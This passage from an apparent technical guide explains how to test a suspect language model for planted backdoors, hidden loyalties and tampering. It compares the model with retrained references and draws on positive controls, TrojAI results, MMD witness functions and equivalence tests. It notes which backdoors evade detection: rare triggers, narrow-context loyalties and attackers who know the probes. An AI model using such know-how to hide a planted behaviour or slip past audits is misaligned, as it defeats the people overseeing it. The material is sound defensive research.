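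A *common trigger* is something that ordinary probes often contain, such as a question mark or a well-known company's name. Here ε is roughly the share of probes that contain the trigger multiplied by how often the trigger works. Both kinds of test should have a reasonable chance of catching the behaviour if ε is more than a few per cent.

Triggered inputs can leave a strong trace in a model's activations. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an experiment in which a simple linear classifier was trained on each layer of language models with planted backdoors, to recognise from the activations when the planted behaviour was occurring. The *AUC* is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one.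 It averaged 93.5% at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing, and almost all the classifiers' performance levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. But these classifiers learned from labelled examples of the behaviour, which a tester with an unknown suspect doesn't have.

A *rare trigger*, such as a random string of characters, will almost certainly be missing from the probe set. The planted behaviour then has no direct effect on the outputs, and a representation test can't detect it either unless planting it changed how the model represents ordinary inputs. Even with one triggered probe among a thousand, CKA was still 0.9997 in the earlier example. The tester has to rely on side effects on ordinary inputs, like those that let Berta and colleagues recognise many poisoned image classifiers from ordinary test images.

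A behaviour that is *active only in a narrow context* may depend on the user's situation or opinions rather than a fixed phrase. The tester can't find it by trying unusual strings, and a general probe set may never create the right situation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that audits without access to a model's internals rarely exposed a hidden loyalty of this kind. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns that such loyalties can escape these audits.

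| Planted behaviour | Output test | Representation test |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | Inferred: good chance if the change exceeds the spread between retrains | Inferred: good chance if the change affects a large component of the activations |
| Common trigger | Inferred: good chance once ε reaches a few per cent | Measured: triggered inputs are recognisable with labelled examples. Inferred: some chance without them |
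| Rare trigger | Measured: side effects sometimes suffice in small image classifiers. Inferred: no direct effect | Inferred: little chance with CKA unless there are side effects |
| Narrow context | Inferred: little chance unless the probes recreate the context | Inferred: the same, unless there are side effects |

None of the measurements comes from the complete retraining test. Gao and colleagues' median power of 77.4% and Jia and colleagues' accuracy of 99.6% both come from easier comparisons, so neither figure measures the complete test's chance of catching a planted behaviour.

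### Positive controls

A tester can measure power directly with positive controls, as follows.

1. Choose several behaviours to plant, and several *training doses* of each. The dose is the number of training examples that teach the behaviour.
2. Train each control by the stated recipe with a fresh seed, and add the planted behaviour in the way an attacker might have done.
3. Have a colleague mix the controls with some clean retrains and hide which are which.
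4. Put these models in the suspect's place one at a time, and run the test exactly as planned for the suspect.
5. Reveal which models were altered, and report how many the test rejected in each group.

Testing the models one at a time matters because two controls with the same planted behaviour may resemble each other. If both were in the pool, each would make the other look less unusual. The clean retrains are a check on the procedure. If the test rejects many more than one in twenty of them, something other than the planted behaviour, such as a different software version, may be setting the new models apart from the references.

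With few controls, the estimate of power is rough. If the test catches 16 of 20, the estimated power is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 94%. The lower end is the power at which the test would catch 16 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the power at which it would catch 16 or fewer equally rarely.

| Controls caught | Estimated power | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
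| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56–94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |

These intervals describe the test with one particular reference ensemble, which is what the tester needs if they will compare the suspect with those same references. The intervals also rely on the controls being independent training runs.

Varying the dose requires new training runs, so 20 controls at each of three doses would take 60 runs. Varying the trigger's frequency takes much less compute, because the tester can put the trigger into 1%, 5% or 20% of the probes and test the same controls again. Since the tester knows what the planted behaviour looks like, they can also count how often each control shows it and plot power against ε. The most useful result may be the smallest ε at which the test catches, say, 80% of the controls.

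If the suspected tampering happened after the main training run, the controls can take even less compute. The tester trains 20 extra clean models and fine-tunes three copies of each, one per dose. This takes 20 full runs and 60 short ones, and gives 20 independent controls at each dose. The three copies of one model share its quirks, so they don't count as three independent controls. A fourth copy of each model, fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data, shows how much of the shift comes from the extra training.

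The tester shouldn't make these copies from the references. A copy would lie unusually close to its parent, which would lower its average distance to the references and make the test look less powerful than it is.

The way a behaviour is planted can greatly affect how easy it is to detect. In the experiment with linear classifiers, the AUC averaged 99.8% when the training text put the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% when the response came at a random later point. A tester who tried only the first method would overestimate how easy such backdoors are to detect.

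### Familiar and unfamiliar behaviours

Power measured on controls that the tester designed usually overstates power against a real attacker. The tester chooses prompts, layers and distances with certain behaviours in mind and, after a few trials, keeps the combination that catches them best. The controls then measure how well the test catches the behaviours it was tuned for. The interval of 56% to 94% doesn't account for this error, because it covers only chance variation among controls of the same kind.

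Using separate controls for tuning and measurement solves only part of the problem, so the tester should also keep whole kinds of behaviour out of the tuning. For example, a tester could tune the test on brand preferences and refusals, then measure its power on models that write insecure code. A separate team that hasn't seen the probe set could design the final controls. The tester would report power separately for familiar and unfamiliar behaviours, because averaging the two would require knowing how likely an attacker is to choose each kind.

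TrojAI used a similar separation. Its organisers divided each collection of clean and altered models into three parts. Teams received the first part to develop their detectors and could submit them about every 12 hours for testing on the second, which stayed on a closed server. Repeated submissions can fit a detector to a hidden test set, so the organisers kept a third part to check for this. In the examples Reese and colleagues give from one image round, detectors often did better on the first part than on the other two, but not noticeably better on the second than on the third.

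An attacker may also know how the test works, and ordinary controls don't simulate that. The tester can ask the separate team to train some controls to evade the test when the team knows both the distance and the probes, and others when it knows only the distance. The difference between the two detection rates shows how much the test depends on keeping its probes secret.

### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

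Studies with hundreds or thousands of models give some idea of how far detection rates can fall. In an early one, *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to detect backdoors from other models' outputs, a method they call Meta Neural Trojan Detection. For each task, they trained 2,048 clean models and 2,048 models with backdoors whose triggers varied randomly in shape, position, pattern and strength. The classifier, a small neural network, learned to tell the two groups apart from their answers to ten queries, which were adjusted during the same training to make the groups easier to separate.

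They then tested it on separate models, 256 clean ones and 256 for each type of attack. They also tried a version that was trained only on clean models and flagged any model that looked different. This version is closer to the retraining test. The table gives the AUC for both versions. A patch trigger replaces a small part of the input (or adds a word or two to a text), and a blended trigger faintly covers the whole input.

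| Task | Clean models only: patch / blended | Clean and altered models: patch / blended |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 62% / 50% or less | 99.8% / 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 64% / 74% | 92% / 95% |
| Spoken commands | 87% / 86% | 99.9% / 99.8% |
| Electricity use | 94% / 99.98% | 98% / 99.98% |
| Film reviews | 50% or less / – | 89% / – |

With examples of altered models, the average was over 97%. Without them, results ranged from no better than guessing to nearly perfect, and Xu and colleagues left the reason to future work.

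The clean-only figures are a reason for caution, but they don't estimate the retraining test's power. The clean models that defined what was normal were trained on only 2% of the task's training data, while the models under test were trained on a separate 50%. On CIFAR-10, the first group averaged 39% accuracy and the clean models under test averaged 61%. An honest model under test was therefore not exchangeable with the first group. References trained by the stated recipe would avoid this mismatch.

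An AUC also makes the rank test look more sensitive than it is. It gives the chance that an altered model outscores one clean model, whereas a 5% test with 19 references requires the suspect to outscore all 19. If clean and altered models' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 97% corresponds to a power of about 76%, and an AUC of 62% to about 10%.

The classifier trained on both groups was good at detecting many unfamiliar backdoors. On five new trigger shapes, its AUC was 97% to 99.9% for digits and 89% to 98% for CIFAR-10. Its AUC was also at least 98% on backdoors that shifted every class to the next one, although each backdoor it was trained on had a single target class.

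The AUC was lower on unfamiliar architectures. On a dog-versus-cat task, Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on five network designs and tested it on a sixth, doing this for each of the six in turn. The AUC ranged from 81% to 90%, which corresponds to a rank-test power of about 30% to 48% under the same assumptions. The unfamiliar design may not account for the whole drop, because they used far fewer training models than in the main experiments and didn't report a comparison with familiar architectures on this task. Each test also had only 16 clean and 16 altered models, so each AUC is uncertain by roughly 14 percentage points either way.

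An attacker who knew the classifier and its queries could always evade it with little loss of accuracy, so Xu and colleagues gave the classifier random weights that the attacker couldn't know and then tuned only the queries. Against attackers who prepared for this version, the AUC was between 76% and 97%.

### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI ran competitions of this kind for several years, on tasks from image classification to language generation. Results varied greatly between rounds and methods. One team's detector, based on simple statistics of the weights, had an AUC of 99% in three rounds but 72% in another that also involved malware detection. In an object-detection round, a linear classifier on the weights scored 52%, while the best competing method scored 93%. Evidently, whether altered models can be detected may depend on the choice of detection score alone.

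Matching units can be in different places in full retrains. One team in the programme removed the effect of position by sorting the values within each block of weights. For models trained from random weights, this raised the linear classifier's AUC from 54% to 87% on digit classifiers and from 44% to 90% on traffic-sign classifiers. For models fine-tuned from existing ones, it lowered the AUC, in one case from 100% to 80%. A tester with access to the weights could also try a distance computed on sorted weights, though the published figures again come from classifiers trained on altered models.

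Reese and colleagues also ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Many did much worse than on their own round, although one team's submissions transferred better with each successive round. The results are shown as heat maps, with no overall average for the drop. In a later analysis, detectors were fairly robust to changes in architecture and source data but very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of epochs, the model's accuracy and the trigger's characteristics. This only partly agrees with the earlier study, where the drop on unfamiliar architectures may have had other causes.

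Weaker backdoors were sometimes much harder to find. In one language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detector from each of four teams had a perfect AUC. The organisers then tested these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In a question-answering round, by contrast, weakening the backdoors lowered the median detector's AUC by less than five percentage points. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the first result is a good reason to include low doses among the positive controls.

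Some of TrojAI's difficulties should affect the retraining test less. Its detectors often raised false alarms over *natural* vulnerabilities, shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data and that look like backdoors. References trained on the same data are likely to learn many of the same shortcuts, so these wouldn't make an honest suspect stand out. The detectors were also very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and number of epochs, and the references share the suspect's stated values for both.

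Model size is a harder problem to solve. Weight analysis became less effective as models grew, and Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme left largely unexplored. For a suspect of that size, the tester has no published detection rate to use and would have to either train positive controls at full scale or accept that the test's power is unknown.

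## Interpreting a rejection or a pass

The test result should change the tester's estimate of how likely it is that someone tampered with the suspect model. How much it should change depends on the test's power and on how likely tampering seemed before the test. The tester has to judge the latter from other evidence, such as signs of an intrusion.

### From a test result to a probability

Suppose 1% of models like the suspect have been altered, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 are altered, and the test rejects 80 of them. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 unaltered ones. Only 80 of the 575 rejected models are altered, so a rejection raises the chance of alteration from 1% to about 14%. Of the 9,425 models that pass, 20 are altered, so a pass lowers the chance to about 0.2%.

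In general, if π is the chance of tampering before the test,

Pr(tampering | rejection) = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

The table repeats the calculation for a test with 10% power, and for a suspect whose developer has good reason to fear an intruder.

| Chance before the test | Power | Chance after a rejection | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 0.9% |
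| 30% | 80% | 87% | 8% |
| 30% | 10% | 46% | 29% |

If the test has 10% power, the tester learns almost nothing from a pass. A lower false-alarm rate makes a rejection more informative. Suppose the tester uses 99 references and a 1% false-alarm rate, with the 68% power calculated earlier for a shift of three standard deviations. If the suspect had a 1% chance of coming from a different distribution before the test, a rejection raises that chance to about 41%.

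These figures assume that every untampered model followed the recipe. Suppose instead that another 5% of models depart from the recipe innocently, and that the test rejects half of those. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test rejects 800 of the 10,000 models: 80 that were tampered with, 250 that departed from the recipe innocently and 470 that followed it. The chance that a rejected model was tampered with is then 10%, so the tester should look for other explanations first.

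### Innocent explanations for a rejection

**A different library or hardware** may explain a rejection. The easiest check is to rerun all the models on the same machine with the same software. If the suspect no longer stands out, the difference was probably in how the models were run. If it still stands out, the tester can train a few models with the suspected library or chip and see whether their scores move towards the suspect's. If they do, the tester can train a full ensemble that way and check whether the suspect stands out from it.

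The rule that Gao and colleagues used for two acceptable number formats also works here. The tester trains a separate ensemble for each plausible version of the recipe and rejects the suspect only if it fails the test against every one. If one of those versions produced the suspect, the false-alarm rate stays at or below α, because a rejection requires the suspect to fail against that version too. Each extra version also gives an altered suspect another chance to pass, which lowers the test's power. The tester should therefore include only versions with some independent support, such as an installation log.

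Companies often don't disclose the ordinary causes of a rejection. When Gao and colleagues published their audit of commercial endpoints, only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that can change a model's answers.

A model may be rejected because of an unrecorded setting, such as the developer stopping training early, changing the batch size or releasing the best of several runs. The tester should ask for the training logs, then train a few models at each plausible value of the setting. Trying enough settings may turn up one that fits by accident, so the tester should confirm the best candidate on probes not used in the search.

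**A different data version.** If the developer recorded a hash of the dataset before training, the tester can compare it with the hash of the stored copy to check whether the files match. Otherwise, the tester can train references on the other version. If the suspect looks ordinary among them, that doesn't clear it, because the other version may contain the planted examples, and every reference would then have trained on them too. The tester still has to inspect what changed between the two versions.

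**An unusual but honest seed.** Honest runs are sometimes outliers, and a loss spike in the suspect's training log would support this explanation. The tester can also repeat the test with fresh references, but the second result isn't independent of the first because the suspect is the same model. Suppose each model has a fixed score, and an honest suspect has outscored 19 references. Its chance of outscoring 19 new ones as well is

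(1/39) / (1/20) = 20/39, or about 51%.

The p-value for outscoring all 38 retrains is 1/39, or 2.6%. Multiplying the two 5% p-values would give 0.25%, but that is valid only if the tests are independent, and they aren't. If the chance of tampering starts at 1% and tampering shifts the score by three standard deviations, two such rejections raise that chance to about 24%. Treating the rejections as independent would give 74%.

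New probes on the same subject mostly measure the same quirk again. Probes on other subjects show how far the difference extends, which may help distinguish a broad cause, such as a different learning rate, from a narrow one.

*Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, by Lloyd and Ghahramani, describes a related check that rules out bad luck in a single run. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that can generate images, on handwritten digits. An MMD test showed that its images differed from real ones for every digit (p < 0.001). They then trained 1,500 models with different seeds, took one image from each, and got the same result, so the mistakes came from the training recipe. A tester can't do this for the suspect because there is only one of it, but can check whether the references share its oddity in a milder form.

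### Locating the difference

Finding where the suspect differs from the references can help the tester choose between these explanations. With access to activations, the tester can compare the suspect's rank at each layer. A change in one layer can spread to later layers, so the earliest layer at which the suspect stands out may be a better clue than the layer with the highest score. To find the probes responsible, the tester can remove one probe at a time, recompute the distances at that layer, and list the probes whose removal brings the suspect closest to the references.

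For outputs, the tester can use the function mentioned earlier that achieves the maximum in MMD, known as the *witness function*. Up to a constant factor, its value for an answer t is:

w(t) = average of k(x, t) over the suspect's answers − average of k(y, t) over the references' answers.

The witness function can reveal differences that don't show up in averages. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions that have the same mean and variance but different shapes.

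In the earlier vehicle example, model A answered "red car" twice and "red bus" once, while model B answered "blue car" twice and "blue bus" once. If A is the suspect and B the reference, the position-matching kernel gives these values:

| Answer t | Average matches with A | Average matches with B | w(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| red bus | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| blue car | 2/3 | 5/3 | −1 |
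| green car | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| red bike | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values depend only on the colour, which is where the two models differ. "Red bike" also gets a value of 1, although neither model gave that answer. As *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) points out, the witness function shows where two distributions differ locally but doesn't estimate the difference. The tester should therefore use the function to rank answers the models actually gave.

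The table is slightly biased because each of A's answers is also compared with itself. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) removes each answer from the average before scoring it. This lowers "red bus" from 1 to 0.67 and "red car" from 1 to 0.83. The correction matters most for rare answers and small samples.

For a real test, the procedure is:

1. Compute the witness function separately for each prompt, with the suspect on one side and the pooled references on the other.
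2. Do the same with each reference in the suspect's place.
3. List the prompts on which the suspect's largest value most exceeds those of the references.
4. Read the suspect's highest-scoring answers to these prompts, along with the references' answers.

Without step 2, prompts on which honest retrains disagree widely could fill the top of the list.

Lloyd and Ghahramani used a similar inspection to find faults in their generated digits. Images at the peaks of the witness function showed that the restricted Boltzmann machines sometimes generated a 0 instead of the requested 7, or a 5 instead of an 8. A deeper network mostly generated the right digits, but some of them looked faded in places. They warn that the witness function can be unreliable for high-dimensional data, so they first reduced each image to two principal components.

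The ranking finds groups of similar answers rather than isolated oddities. Dorigo distinguishes an observation that is unusual in itself from one that belongs to an excess of similar observations. A planted brand preference produces the second kind, since no single recommendation is suspicious but there are too many of them. If the planted behaviour is active in a share ε of answers, the witness function shrinks in proportion to ε and MMD² in proportion to ε². A strange answer that appears only once may get a low value, so the tester should also read the rarest answers.

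The list is a guide for investigation and doesn't provide a second p-value. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) learns a witness function on one part of the data and tests it on another. This can confirm that two models answer differently, but honest retrains also answer differently from one another.

Even a confirmed difference shows only that the suspect departed from the recipe. MMD is a poor measure of harm. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD of two endpoints and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.392). In several cases the MMD was large because both models failed but in different ways, for instance with one writing incorrect code and the other producing nonsense. A dangerous behaviour with a rare trigger can have serious consequences even though the MMD is tiny. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such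 as access logs or records of who changed a file.

### What to report after a pass

After a pass, the tester should report the smallest effect that the test would probably have detected. If scores follow a bell curve, the rank test with 19 references has 80% power at the 5% level against a shift of about 2.8 standard deviations. Suppose honest retrains answer yes to a question about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The tester can then report an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 14 points, and a lower chance for smaller rises. With positive controls, the tester can report a more direct result, such as the smallest training dose at which the test detected 80% of the altered models.

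A high p-value is no substitute for this information. Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a bell curve to 66 historical measurements of the speed of light, deliberately ignoring two outliers. An MMD test gave p ≈ 0.5 even though the curve fit the outliers very badly, because the test's smooth kernel mainly responds to differences that involve many data points. Lloyd and Ghahramani don't consider this a failure, because a test designed to detect too many kinds of difference has little power against any of them.

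### Equivalence testing

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin θ, and the test rejects it only if the data show that they are closer than that. Drug researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper medicine works about as well as an existing one. For a distance D, the hypotheses are:

H₀: D(Q, P) ≥ θ, and H₁: D(Q, P) < θ.

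With low power, an ordinary test usually passes the suspect model whether or not it comes from the same distribution as the retrains, whereas an equivalence test usually fails to show that the distributions are close.

Suppose the tester wants to show that the suspect's share of yes answers is within 10 percentage points of the recipe's average. The suspect gives yes in 52% of 10,000 answers, and 19 references average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.25 points, which gives a 90% interval from −0.2 to 4.2 points. The interval lies between −10 and 10, so the tester can conclude, at the 5% level, that the difference is smaller than the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.

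Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, extend the idea to whole distributions by using MMD as the distance. One of their tests assumes that the estimate of MMD² roughly follows a bell curve. When the margin is small, that approximation breaks down and the test declares equivalence too often. Their alternative estimates the sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, and declares equivalence only if

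estimated MMD + allowance for sampling error < θ.

In their experiments, this version kept the error rate under control, though it generally had less power.

The margin is hard to choose. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin that gives the test a chosen power, such as 80%, when the two distributions are identical. That margin reflects what the sample size can establish, but the tester still has to decide whether a difference that large would matter.

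Liu and Gandy's method compares samples, so applying it to two models' answers can show that those models behave alike on the probe set, but not that the suspect came from the stated recipe. An equivalence test between the recipe and the process that produced the suspect would need many models from that process, and the tester has only one.

### The limit on any test's power

Some alterations may be undetectable however many references the tester trains. Let P be the distribution of models from honest training and Q the distribution from altered training. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set A of possible models:

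TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Once the tester has fixed the references and the rules, the test rejects a certain set of models. Altered training can produce a model in that set with a probability at most TV(P, Q) higher than honest training can. This remains true after averaging over possible reference ensembles, so

power ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

If the distance is 0.02, no test with a 5% false-alarm rate has more than 7% power. A rejection would then raise a 1% chance of tampering to 1.4% at most. A better kernel, more probes or access to the weights wouldn't raise these limits, because they hold even for a test that uses everything about the finished model.

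Nobody can calculate this distance directly for a large model, but positive controls give a rough lower bound. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has 80% power against an alteration, the distance for that alteration must be at least 0.75. Low measured power is harder to interpret, because the distance may be small or the tester may have chosen a poor score.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for a restricted class of feedforward networks, this distance can be small even though the altered model contains a backdoor. Nobody seems to have shown the same for ordinarily trained language models.
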